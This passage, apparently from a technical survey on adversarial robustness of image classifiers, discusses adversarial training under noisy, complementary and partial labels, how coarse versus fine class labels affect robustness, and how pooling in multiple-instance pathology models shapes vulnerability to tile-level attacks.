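Adversarial training also fails to fit many correct labels. Sanyal and colleagues compared ResNet-50 models trained on CIFAR-10 with different $\ell_2$ budgets:

| Clean accuracy | Ordinary training | Budget 0.25 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 100.0% | 97.2% | 86.0% |
| Test images | 95.3% | 92.8% | 81.6% |

At a budget of 1, the adversarially trained model gets about 7,000 training images wrong, far more than the number of labelling errors found in CIFAR-10. Many of the images that adversarially trained models misclassify are rare but correctly labelled. Sanyal and colleagues showed this with self-influence, which measures how much less likely a model is to classify an image correctly if that image is left out of training. A typical dog image has low self-influence because the model can learn the same thing from other dog images. The training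 images that only the adversarially trained model got wrong had unusually high self-influence.

They also found pairs of nearly identical unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set. The ordinary model classified both correctly by memorising the training image, but the adversarially trained model got both wrong. Anyone who uses adversarial training to suppress labelling errors should therefore measure accuracy on rare subgroups separately, because a large drop there can have little effect on overall accuracy.

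### Counting attack steps to find wrong labels

Adversarial training protects mislabelled images poorly, so Zhu and colleagues proposed using this weakness to find them. Their measure $\kappa$ is the smallest number of PGD steps that makes the model's prediction differ from the given label. The prediction for a typical, correctly labelled image may still match its label after all ten steps, while the prediction for a mislabelled image often differs from its label after one step or none.

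Their algorithm checks each image during adversarial training and replaces its label with the model's prediction if two conditions hold:

$$\kappa(x,y) < K_0 \quad \text{and} \quad L(f(x),y) > L_0$$

where $K_0$ and $L_0$ are thresholds. Suppose the model gives a photograph labelled "dog" a 2% probability of being a dog and a 90% probability of being a cat. It needs no attack steps and has a loss of 3.9, so the algorithm changes the label to "cat". An unusual beagle to which the model gives a 55% probability of "dog" may fail after one step, but its loss is only 0.6, so it keeps its label.

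The second condition protects some rare examples but not all. If the model confidently mistakes the beagle for a cat, the algorithm replaces a correct label with a wrong one. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, the images with few steps included some that were correctly labelled but had odd shapes or confusing backgrounds.

In their plots, the number of steps separated correct from wrong labels better than the loss did. The advantage was largest when 40% of labels had been switched to one particular neighbouring class, because the two groups' losses then overlapped heavily. Part of the separation probably comes from images with $\kappa = 0$, where the model already disagrees with the label. These images can be identified without an attack, so a useful further test would compare the step count with simply checking whether the model disagrees with the label.

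The same algorithm can produce a labeller for unlabelled images. An ordinary labeller was more accurate on unaltered images, but its accuracy fell sharply when an attacker had perturbed more than about 20% of the unlabelled images, while the adversarially trained labeller remained useful. Robust self-training uses an ordinary labeller, which is therefore a good choice only if nobody has tampered with the unlabelled data.

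### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy late in training, can happen even when every original label is correct. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute it to the labels of the attacked images. An attack may make a photograph of a dog slightly ambiguous, but the photograph is still labelled "dog" with 100% probability. If the correct probabilities are now 90% "dog" and 10% "cat", they count this as a noise rate of 10%.

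They proved a lower bound on this noise rate. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$p_e \ge \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

Here $q$ is the average probability of the assigned label before the attack, $L$ limits how fast the true label probabilities change with the input, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the lowest and highest curvature of those probabilities. For small budgets, the bound grows with $\epsilon$. If every original image is unambiguous, so that $q=1$, the bound does not guarantee any noise. Robust overfitting followed the same pattern in their experiments, disappearing at small budgets and also when they kept only images that a group of models classified confidently.

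To separate the effect of the labels from the rest of adversarial training, Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained on them normally. At a budget of 16/255, this also produced overfitting. Random Gaussian noise did not, even at 80/255, which suggests that the content of the perturbation matters and not just its size.

But the term "label noise" overstates this problem. Researchers choose a perturbation budget of 8/255 so that a person still sees the same class. The label "dog" is therefore still correct after the perturbation, but it is too certain.

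Their remedy is to train one model adversarially and use its predictions on attacked images to soften the labels for a second:

$$\text{target} = \lambda f(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\,y$$

Here $y$ puts all the probability on the assigned class, and the temperature $T$ makes the first model's predictions less confident when it is above 1. A validation set determines both settings, which were $T=1.47$ and $\lambda=0.8$ on CIFAR-10. If the first model's softened prediction is 70% "dog", the new target is 76% "dog". The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

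| Data set | Original labels, best checkpoint | Original labels, end of training | Softened labels, best checkpoint | Softened labels, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

Softening the labels nearly removes the drop late in training. On CIFAR-10, though, stopping at the best checkpoint recovers 5.9 points, and softening adds only 1.7 more but requires a second round of adversarial training. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also connects robust overfitting with memorising overconfident labels, and proposes letting the model refine its own labels during training.

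Early stopping also helps when some labels really are wrong, because networks tend to fit those labels last, as in the toy MNIST problem of Sanyal and colleagues. Adversarial training slows this memorisation but doesn't prevent it, so the stopping point still matters. If the attacked validation set used to choose that point also contains random label errors, they lower every checkpoint's score by a similar proportion, so the score should still peak at about the same point in training.

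### Complementary labels

A complementary label, such as "not a cat", is easy to give but carries very little information. With ten equally likely classes, it provides about 0.15 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for an ordinary label.

*Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) studies the case in which each image has one such label, drawn at random from the wrong classes. Ordinary training can use these labels through a corrected loss. For $K$ classes and a complementary label $\bar y$, one version is

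$$\bar L(x,\bar y) = -(K-1)\,L(x,\bar y) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} L(x,j)$$

This loss, averaged over all the complementary labels an image could have received, equals the ordinary loss for its true class. Training works because each update combines many images, which lets the errors of individual labels cancel.

An attack can't use such an average because it perturbs each image using that image's single label. Suppose the model gives a dog photograph probabilities of 60% "dog", 35% "wolf" and 5% "cat", and the label is "not a cat". Raising the corrected loss mostly means making the photograph look more like a cat to the model. If the attack raises "cat" to 10% by lowering "wolf" to 30%, "dog" stays at 60%. Training then omits the perturbation most likely to fool the model, which would make it classify the dog as a wolf.

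Measurements on Kuzushiji, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes, are consistent with this account. Attacks based on complementary labels reduced the probability of the true class less than attacks based on ordinary labels. The updates also had problems, because gradients from different images pointed in widely different directions and almost no gradient reached the network's first layer early in training.

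The simplest solution is to train in two stages. An ordinary model first learns from the complementary labels and predicts a class for every training image. A second model then trains adversarially with these predictions as labels, much as in robust self-training.

The paper's own method does both jobs in one run by making the attacks gradually larger and better informed. Over the first $E_s$ epochs, the budget at epoch $e$ rises smoothly from zero:

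$$\epsilon_e = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi e}{E_s}\right)$$

Meanwhile, the loss shifts from "any class except $\bar y$" to a single predicted class $\hat y$:

$$\bar L(x,\bar y) = -(K-1)\log\left(\gamma\sum_{j\neq\bar y}p_j(x) + (1-\gamma)\,p_{\hat y}(x)\right)$$

The weight $\gamma$ falls steadily from 1 to 0. The prediction $\hat y$ is the class other than $\bar y$ with the highest probability in a running average of the model's outputs. With $E_s=50$, the budget is about a tenth of its full size at epoch 10, when $\gamma$ is 0.8, and half its full size at epoch 25, when $\gamma$ is 0.5. Once the attack reaches full strength, it is directed against one specific class, as with an ordinary label.

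The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column shows the most robust of seven attempts to use a complementary loss directly in adversarial training.

| Data set and budget | Ordinary labels | Gradual attacks | Two stages | Direct combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% / 92.5% | 99.2% / 92.4% | 99.1% / 92.1% | 97.2% / 85.4% |
| Kuzushiji, 0.3 | 95.9% / 70.6% | 91.6% / 68.8% | 89.8% / 64.6% | 35.5% / 22.0% |
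| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.1% / 43.5% | 65.9% / 40.3% | 65.0% / 38.9% | 15.4% / 12.9% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 92.0% / 47.1% | 90.5% / 47.5% | 90.6% / 47.3% | About 20% / 20% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from obtaining an explicit class for each image, since the two-stage method does almost as well as the gradual one on every dataset except Kuzushiji. In ablations of the gradual method, the growing budget alone was enough for good results on Kuzushiji but helped little on CIFAR-10, where the predicted classes mattered more.

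On CIFAR-10, the gap is 3.2 points in robustness and 12.2 points in clean accuracy. The model trained with gradual attacks retains 61% of its clean accuracy under attack, against 56% for the model with ordinary labels. These results show no sign that complementary labels make an adversarially trained model more fragile, although the less accurate model may retain more of its accuracy because the images it gets right are easier.

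The true gap may be wider than 3.2 points because the control looks weak. Dong and colleagues reached 47.35% with ordinary labels, the same budget and a similar network, nearly four points above the control in this table. Better training settings might have helped the complementary-label model too. The experimenters also chose each model's checkpoint by its accuracy on attacked test images, which requires true labels that someone with only complementary labels wouldn't have.

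### Partial labels

A complementary label is an extreme form of partial label, in which every class but one is a candidate. In *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the simple method of averaging the loss over all the candidates. By "robustness" they mean tolerance of ambiguous training labels.

Lv and colleagues found that the choice of loss matters a great deal. For an image labelled "dog or wolf", cross-entropy averaged over the two candidates is lowest when the model gives each class 50%, so a network that fits every label exactly never favours one over the other. A bounded loss such as $1-p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a candidate, is equally low for any split between the two. Other dogs will have labels such as "dog or cat", and "dog" is the only answer that fits them all. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10,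 averaging a bounded form of cross-entropy often matched or beat a leading method that tries to identify the true candidate during training. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, bounded losses tolerate candidate sets that sometimes omit the true class.

These results concern ordinary training, but the same reasoning suggests that an attack would raise the average cross-entropy most by lowering the probability of a false candidate label, which does the model no harm. Suppose a dog photograph has the candidate labels "dog" and "wolf", and the model gives them 90% and 1%. Reducing "wolf" to 0.1% adds 1.15 to the loss, while reducing "dog" to 50% adds only 0.29. Using the candidates' total probability instead avoids this problem, but then moving probability from "dog" to "wolf" doesn't raise the loss, so the model never learns to resist that change.

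It is therefore better to choose one candidate label for each image before generating adversarial examples. This should be easier than with complementary labels, since a set of two candidates out of ten classes still provides about 2.3 bits of information about the true label.

### Choosing a procedure by label fault

The complementary-label results favour using ordinary training to obtain one class per image before training adversarially. Extending this recommendation to partial labels, or to data in which only some positive examples have labels, is an inference that has not been tested.

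| Label fault | Procedure to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Robust self-training | The labeller makes systematic mistakes |
| Scattered wrong labels | TRADES, stopped at the best accuracy on attacked validation data | The model ignores rare correct examples |
| Consistently wrong labels | Relabelling the affected classes by hand | Adversarial training makes the wrong rule more stable |
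| Several candidate labels | A labeller trained with a bounded loss, then adversarial training on its choices | Some candidates almost always appear together |
| Complementary labels | Two-stage training, then gradual attacks if a few more points matter | The labeller is inaccurate on hard data |
| Positive labels only | A labeller designed for such data, then adversarial training | A wrong estimate of how common positives are |

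When label errors are scattered, attack steps and loss can also be used to list suspicious images. Having a person check that list is safer than relabelling the images automatically, particularly if rare cases matter. Checking even a few hundred would show whether most of the listed images are mislabelled or just unusual.

Some methods address both problems together, including *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (2024) and *rSDNet* (2026). The appropriate baseline for such a method is early-stopped TRADES trained on the same wrong labels, with AutoAttack as the test. Comparing it only with a final checkpoint could credit the method with several points of robust accuracy that early stopping alone would have given.

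## Coarse class labels and the features a model learns

A coarse label such as "animal" is correct for every photograph of a deer, so a network that fits it doesn't create the small regions of wrong predictions that label noise causes. If a model trained on "animal" is more fragile than one trained on the species, this is probably because the two models learn different features.

### Scoring on broad classes

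Training on coarse labels and testing on coarse classes have separate effects. *On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers* (Alkhouri, Bak and colleagues) defines coarse robustness as the average size of the smallest change that moves a prediction out of its group of classes. For any one model, this is at least as large as the average for the smallest change that causes any error, because a change that moves a prediction out of its group, such as from "deer" to "truck", also causes an ordinary error.

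They measured both quantities on one CIFAR-10 network, using the $\ell_2$ norm. On average, a change of 0.149 was enough to cause a mistake of any kind. Moving a prediction out of its group took 0.216 when the groups were animals, aeroplanes with ships, and cars with trucks, and 0.171 with three arbitrary groups. The same network can therefore look 45% more robust just because the test ignores mistakes within a group.

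Detailed classes have the opposite effect. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained network on different sets of 50 bird species and attacked each version with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The average perturbation, relative to the size of the image, was 0.0095 for a set of very similar species and 0.0216 for a set of more distinct ones.

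Attacking each classifier on its own classes could therefore make detailed labels look harmful, which is why both models should face the coarse task.

### A straight boundary with thin margins

Sanyal and colleagues give a geometric example of how coarse labels could harm robustness. The inputs lie in discs in the plane. One class has discs centred on (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and so on, and the other has discs centred on (2,1), (3,2), (4,3) and so on. If every disc has a radius of 0.35, the straight line $x_1 - x_2 = 0.5$ separates the two classes perfectly, but the margin is less than 0.004 because every centre is only 0.354 from the line.

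A classifier with a staircase-shaped boundary has much wider margins. It rounds both coordinates to whole numbers and checks whether their sum is even or odd. Every centre is then 0.5 from the nearest boundary, so the margin is 0.15. If an attacker can move inputs by 0.145, the staircase makes no errors, while the line gets about 14% of inputs wrong. Sanyal and colleagues prove a weaker general result, that every line separating the classes has a robust error above 0.05% when an attacker can move inputs by more than 0.02. The staircase and the line both have 100% clean accuracy, so that measure can't distinguish them.

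Finer labels make the robust boundary available to a simpler model. If every disc has its own label, a linear model can compute one score per disc,

$$s_c(x) = c^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|c\|^2$$

where $c$ is the disc's centre. The highest score belongs to the nearest centre. Merging the answers back into two classes gives the same wide margins as the staircase. A linear model with only two labels can't do this because its boundary has to be a straight line.

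A neural network can represent the staircase with either set of labels, so for networks the choice of labels matters only if it changes the boundary that training finds. In the experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, a deep network trained normally on two labels learned a simple boundary with thin margins. Training the network with one label per disc instead widened the margins.

### How gradient descent merges features

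Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, explain why a network may prefer the fragile solution. Their inputs form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions:

$$x = \mu_j + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

The cluster centres $\mu_j$ are at right angles to one another and have length $\sqrt d$. About half the clusters are positive and the rest are negative. A coarse label gives only the cluster's sign, while a fine label identifies the cluster itself.

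The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the input and replaces negative results with zero. Half of the neurons add to the positive score and half to the negative score. Gradient descent trains the hidden layer from very small initial weights, while the output layer stays fixed.

At each step, gradient descent adds to a neuron's weights a multiple of every example in its class that activates it. After the first step, all positive examples activate all positive neurons, whichever cluster they come from. Each neuron therefore accumulates all the positive centres. If one cluster falls behind, its examples have a higher loss and so a larger gradient, which lets it catch up. Li and colleagues prove that the weights of every positive neuron approach

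$$w_+ \approx \lambda \sum_{j \in J_+} \frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2}$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters and $\lambda$ grows slowly during training. This is the average of the positive centres, up to a constant factor. The negative neurons learn the average of the negative centres in the same way.

The averaged features classify clean inputs almost perfectly but are easy to attack. Suppose there are five positive and five negative clusters. An input from a positive cluster has a positive score of about 1 and a negative score of about 0, in suitable units. The attacker subtracts a tenth of each positive centre from the input and adds a tenth of each negative centre. The five subtractions together lower the positive score to 0.5, and the five additions raise the negative score to 0.5. Any larger change in the same direction causes an error.

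With one label per cluster, each neuron learns a single centre:

$$w_j \approx \lambda \frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2}$$

If the highest cluster score decides the answer, small changes along many centres no longer add up, and the attacker has to move the input halfway from its own centre to a centre in the other class. The table shows the approximate length of the smallest successful change for $d = 3072$, ignoring noise. Each centre has a length of 55.4.

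| Number of clusters | Averaged features, $\sqrt{d/k}$ | Separate features, $\sqrt{d/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 39.2 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 39.2 |

The more clusters a coarse label covers, the more sensitive the model becomes to small input changes. If each class has only one cluster, coarse labels do no harm because there are no separate clusters to average.

The theorem gives the same comparison without exact constants. Robust accuracy is close to zero with coarse labels at a budget proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$, but close to 100% with fine labels at a budget proportional to $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Both networks have nearly perfect clean accuracy, so nearly all of the difference in robust accuracy is boundary error.

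The proof requires $d$ to be at least of the order of $k^{10}$, which is ten billion for ten clusters, ignoring constants. The effect doesn't seem to require so many dimensions, since Li and colleagues also observed it in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples. It persisted with 50,000 examples and also appeared when the centres had unequal lengths. But it depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights, so coarse labels alone don't make averaging inevitable.

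Fine labels don't guarantee separate features either. Li and colleagues construct a network in which the weights for each cluster contain that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its coarse class. It identifies every cluster correctly and has almost no training loss. But in the example above, a change of about 28 is enough to make it misclassify an input when there are ten clusters, and about 11 when there are a hundred. Fine labels help in the theorem because gradient descent finds the solution with separate features.

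### Tests on images

Li and colleagues first looked for averaging in the last layers of an image classifier. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small network like the one in the theorem, and trained only the last two layers. Each neuron's weights pointed about equally towards all five classes in its group when there were two labels, but mainly towards one class when there were ten. This supports the theory for a shallow classifier whose inputs already form clusters, but it doesn't show that a deep network averages features when it learns them from pixels.

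They then trained ResNet-18 models from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with either two labels or all ten. The two classes were odd and even digits for MNIST, and the first five and last five classes in the data set's usual order for CIFAR-10. They tested both models on the two-class task under PGD attacks. The model trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both data sets, in the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

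However, the two CIFAR-10 groups do not represent a coarse label like "animal" well. One contains aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and the other contains dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The classes in each group have little in common, so the task resembles the theorem's unrelated clusters.

CIFAR-100 is a better test because most of its 20 coarse classes are natural groups such as flowers and trees. Sanyal and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the 100 fine classes and another on the 20 coarse ones. They converted the fine-label model into a coarse classifier by summing its logits, the scores before conversion to probabilities, within each coarse class. Its error under PGD was lower than that of the coarse-label model at every budget they tried. *Choice of Representation Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, a workshop version of the work by Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, reports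 the same benefit on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in broad classes.

The effect has the same direction on four image data sets, which is good evidence that fine labels improve measured robustness under ordinary training. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also lists coarse labels as a cause of vulnerability, but only when summarising one paper's hypothesis, so it adds little independent support.

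Part of the robustness gain may come from higher clean accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) found that a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes separated animals from vehicles with 99.20% accuracy, against 98.42% for a network trained on only those two groups. A difference this small could explain only a small robustness gap. The difference could be larger with the 20 coarse classes of CIFAR-100, so a comparison on that dataset should also report the share of clean accuracy each model retains under attack.

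### Summed logits and stronger attacks

Summing logits can give a different coarse label from summing probabilities. For example, if a model gives "dog" a logit of 8, four other animals logits of -3 each, and five vehicles logits of 1 each, the probability of "dog" is 99.5%. But the animal logits add up to -4 and the vehicle logits to 5, so summing logits would classify the dog as a vehicle.

Whether one sums probabilities or logits also matters in the cluster model. The theorem of Li and colleagues is for summed probabilities. Converting logits to probabilities lets the largest logit dominate, so small increases in many others have little effect. When one sums the logits directly, these increases add up. With ten clusters, the smallest successful change then falls from 39.2 to about 22.6, not far above the 17.5 for averaged features.

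Li and colleagues summed probabilities in the first version of their experiments and logits in the later version. The fine-label models were more robust in both, so the result probably doesn't depend on this choice. But the size of the benefit might depend on it, and is worth measuring with summed probabilities because summing them is also the more natural way to use the model.

The lack of stronger attacks is a more important gap, because all these image experiments used PGD, which can overstate the robustness of very confident models. The direction of the bias is hard to predict. If the two-class model is overconfident, PGD would hide some of the benefit of fine labels, but summing many logits can produce very large scores, which would lead PGD to exaggerate the benefit. Running AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, at budgets well below 8/255, would settle this with fairly little compute.

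### Does the benefit survive adversarial training?

Adversarial training might make fine labels unnecessary, because it penalises thin margins directly. On the disc data, Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial training with two labels gave even wider margins than ordinary training with one label per disc.

Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite order on their synthetic clusters. Adversarial training with two labels made the network learn more separate features and greatly improved its robustness, but ordinary training with ten labels did slightly better. They chose the training budget that gave the best robustness, so a badly chosen budget does not explain the difference. The two results probably differ because the experiments used different data.

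Neither experiment combined fine labels with adversarial training, although practitioners need that comparison. If adversarial training already separates the features, fine labels may add very little, but they could still improve clean accuracy.

One could test this by adversarially training one model on CIFAR-100's fine labels and another on its coarse labels. For both models, the attacks used in training and testing should try to change the coarse class.

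Separate features may not always be better. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) find in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that features shared by several classes are typically useful for robust classification. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both cars and trucks. They help a model little in separating cars from trucks, but are very useful for separating vehicles from animals.

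The cluster model assumes that its centres are at right angles, so they share no features. Suppose instead that half of each centre's squared length comes from a component shared by all the clusters in its coarse class. Averaging then preserves the shared component and dilutes the rest. With ten clusters, the smallest change that fools the averaged network rises from 17.5 to about 30.4, compared with 39.2 for separate features.

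Coarse labels should therefore do less harm when the classes they merge are alike. Replacing breed labels with "dog" may reduce robustness only slightly, whereas a label such as "defective product", which covers unrelated kinds of damage, could reduce it much more. This prediction comes from a simple model, but comparing natural and random groupings of the same CIFAR-100 classes could test it.

### Using coarse and fine labels together

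Coarsely labelled examples can be useful when fine labels are scarce. *Nested Learning For Multi-Granular Tasks* (2020) compared models trained only on finely labelled data with models trained on the same data plus extra examples with coarser labels. The extra examples improved accuracy on the fine task, including under adversarial attack. They added new inputs as well as labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

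Alkhouri and colleagues instead gave every CIFAR-10 image both a fine and a coarse label and added separate outputs for the coarse classes. With the natural groups, the average change needed for a coarse error rose from 0.216 to 0.396. But the comparison favored the new network, because an attack on it counted as successful only if it fooled both the fine and the coarse outputs. Their proof that this training improves coarse robustness makes the same uneven comparison, and it also treats the fine outputs of two separately trained networks as identical.

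The average change needed to cause any error rose less, from 0.149 to 0.192. Two arbitrary groupings raised it slightly more, to 0.202 and 0.207, so the meaning of the coarse classes can't explain this gain. On Fashion-MNIST, a data set of clothing images, the average fell slightly in two of four cases.

The detail of the labels used in pretraining may also affect a model's robustness after fine-tuning. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into broader ones before pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on another task. Coarser labels generally lowered robustness, but reducing the number of classes to 232 made only a small difference. Robustness here means accuracy on photographs that differ naturally from the training data, so the result doesn't show how these models would perform under attack.

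If fine labels already exist, training on them and summing the predicted probabilities within each coarse class takes little extra work. If they don't, one could cluster the inputs within each coarse class and use the cluster numbers as labels. This should work almost perfectly in the model of Li and colleagues, because the clusters are far apart. But in photographs, the clusters may reflect background or lighting instead of species, and the features that separate them could be easy to attack.

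## Testing models trained on bag labels: how pooling spreads or concentrates an attack

In multiple-instance learning, a label applies to a whole bag of instances, whereas a coarse class label applies to a single input. The pooling step that combines the instances largely determines how much an attacker gains by altering a few of them. Pooling is part of the architecture, and a model trained with full labels could use it too, so it is easy to blame bag labels for a weakness that comes from pooling.

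Most of the evidence comes from pathology. A whole-slide image is a microscope scan of a slice of tissue and can contain billions of pixels. Software cuts the scan into thousands of small tiles, an image encoder turns each tile into a list of features, and the pooling step combines these lists. Usually only the whole slide has a label, such as "tumour".

### Mean, max and attention pooling

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, distinguish two designs. An instance-level model scores every instance and pools the scores. An embedding-level model pools the instances' features and then classifies the result. For a bag with feature vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the common pooling steps are

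$$z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad z_{\text{max}} = \max_{i} h_i, \qquad z_{\text{att}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i h_i$$

Max pooling takes the maximum of each feature separately. In attention pooling, a small network computes the weights from the features:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j}}, \qquad u_i = w^\top \tanh(V h_i)$$

Here $w$ and $V$ are learned, and the weights add up to 1. Ilse and colleagues proposed attention because mean and max pooling can't adapt to the data, and because the weights can show a doctor which tiles led to a diagnosis.

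To see how far an attacker can move the prediction, let $s_i$ be the score the model would give a bag containing only instance $i$. The model classifies a bag as positive if its score $S$ is above zero. With a linear classifier, $S$ is the average of the $s_i$ under mean pooling and their weighted average under attention pooling. For max pooling, the simplest case is the instance-level model, where $S$ is the highest $s_i$. Suppose the attacker can alter $k$ of the bag's $n$ instances, shifting each one's score by at most $\Delta$.

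| Pooling | Largest possible rise in $S$ | Largest possible fall in $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $k\Delta/n$ | $k\Delta/n$ |
| Attention, with unchanged weights | $A\Delta$ | $A\Delta$ |
| Max | $\Delta$, even if $k=1$ | The smaller of $\Delta$ and $s_{(1)} - s_{(k+1)}$ |

$A$ is the altered instances' total share of the attention, and $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score in the bag.

In a slide with 13,255 tiles, any 10 tiles carry 0.075% of the weight under mean pooling. If the 10 tiles an attacker alters hold 40% of the attention, a figure assumed here for illustration, they carry about 530 times as much under attention pooling. If the bag score is 2 above the decision threshold and the attacker can shift each altered tile's score by 10, the bag score moves by only 0.0075 under mean pooling, and the attacker would need to alter about 2,650 tiles to change the prediction. Under attention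 pooling, the 10 tiles move the bag score by 4, twice the shift needed.

### When the attention moves too

Altering a tile also changes its attention. Let $A'$ be the altered tiles' new share, $m$ and $m'$ their average scores before and after the attack, and $r$ the average score of the untouched tiles, with all averages weighted by attention. The softmax formula keeps the untouched tiles' weights in proportion to one another, so $r$ stays the same, and the change in the bag score is exactly

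$$S' - S = A\,(m' - m) + (A' - A)(m' - r)$$

The first term is the effect of the new scores at the old weights. The second is the effect of the new weights.

In the example, suppose every tile scores 2 and the attack lowers ten of them to −8. If those ten tiles' share of the attention rises from 40% to 90%, the bag score falls to −7. If their share drops to 5%, the bag score falls only to 1.5, and the attack fails even though it changed the tiles' scores by the same amount.

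The attention formula limits this, though not very strictly. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, an attacker can multiply the odds of an instance's attention share by at most $e^{2\|w\|_1}$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in $w$. If all 13,255 tiles start with equal attention, raising one tile's $u_i$ by 9.5 gives it half of the total, which is possible once $\|w\|_1$ exceeds 4.75.

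For very small changes, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, derive the effect of attention for a linear classifier:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial u_j} = a_j\,(s_j - S)$$

If an instance has the same score as its bag, changing its attention weight therefore has no first-order effect on the bag's score, however large the weight is. A gradient-based attack that starts from such an instance can at first use only the direct effect of changing the instance's score. Once that score has moved away from the bag's score, the attack can also use attention.

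Standard attacks can underestimate how vulnerable a model is through its attention weights. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) studied vision transformers, which use attention to combine parts of an image. In most of the layers they measured, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the features, so PGD in effect treated the weights as constant. They designed attacks that target the attention scores before the softmax. With these attacks, a patch covering 0.5% of an image, whose pixels the attacker could set freely, lowered one transformer's ImageNet accuracy to as low as 0%.

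These image models were trained with full labels, so attention can be a weakness even without weak supervision. The exact factor of 20 may not apply to bag models, which use a different attention formula.

### Why max pooling is lopsided

*Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) points out that under max pooling, a single negative instance with a high score is enough to make the model label a negative bag positive, and that small input changes can produce such scores in deep networks.

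Large bags make this worse. Suppose an attacker can push only one normal tile in a thousand above the threshold. A tumour-free slide with 13,255 tiles would contain about 13 such tiles on average, and if they occur independently, the chance that it contains none is about two in a million. An attacker who can search for a suitable tile will therefore nearly always succeed.

Turning a positive bag negative is much harder, because the attacker has to push every high-scoring instance below the threshold. If the attack has a 90% chance of working on each tumour tile, independently of the others, its chance of success is 35% for a slide with ten tumour tiles and about 3 in 100,000 for a slide with a hundred. Max pooling should therefore protect well against missed tumours, except very small ones, but poorly against false alarms.

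This holds only for models that pool scores. If a model instead takes the maximum of each feature across instances and then classifies the result, one altered instance can raise a feature that counts against the positive class and so hide a tumour.

Experiments on pathology models show a similar asymmetry. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, altered one randomly chosen tile per slide by at most 4/255. The attack needs no labels and moves the model's representation of the slide as far as it can. On Camelyon16, a collection of lymph-node slides with and without breast-cancer metastases, the attack succeeded more often on normal slides than on tumour slides. The one-step version reduced the accuracy of one model, TITAN, from 98.3% to 41.8%. About 40% of the slides in Camelyon16 contain a tumour, so 41.8% is roughly what a model would score by classifying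 every slide as tumour.

However, TITAN and the other two models in the study use more complicated learned pooling. Altering a normal tile in a tumour slide sometimes changed the prediction to "normal", which could not happen if only the highest score counted. The asymmetry may therefore come from the task, because almost any strange-looking tile could move a slide away from "normal", while no particular feature makes a tumour slide look healthy.

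### Attacking the tiles with the most attention

*Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification* (Yao, 2022) attacked CLAM, a pathology pipeline with a pretrained encoder and attention pooling. The task was to tell apart two types of lung cancer using 1,001 slides. For each slide, the attack changed only the most influential tiles, those with the most attention, by one gradient step.

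The slides had 13,255 tiles on average. Changing fewer than 20 of them by 3 colour levels out of 255 lowered accuracy significantly. Yao contrasts this with an earlier study by Laleh and colleagues, in which attackers had to alter a large share of the tiles to fool traditional bag classifiers. We would expect this difference from the formulas for mean and attention pooling. Both kinds of model had learned from slide labels, so the labels alone can't explain the difference.

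In most successful attacks, one or more of the altered tiles received extremely high attention, which Yao calls attention hijacking. In the equation for the change in bag score, $A'$ is then much larger than $A$, so the altered scores get more weight than the original ones did.

Such a jump might reveal the attack, so Yao added a second step that moves the attention back towards its original values. The attack remained effective, and the attention looked far more normal. Inspecting an attention map is therefore not a reliable way to detect tampering.

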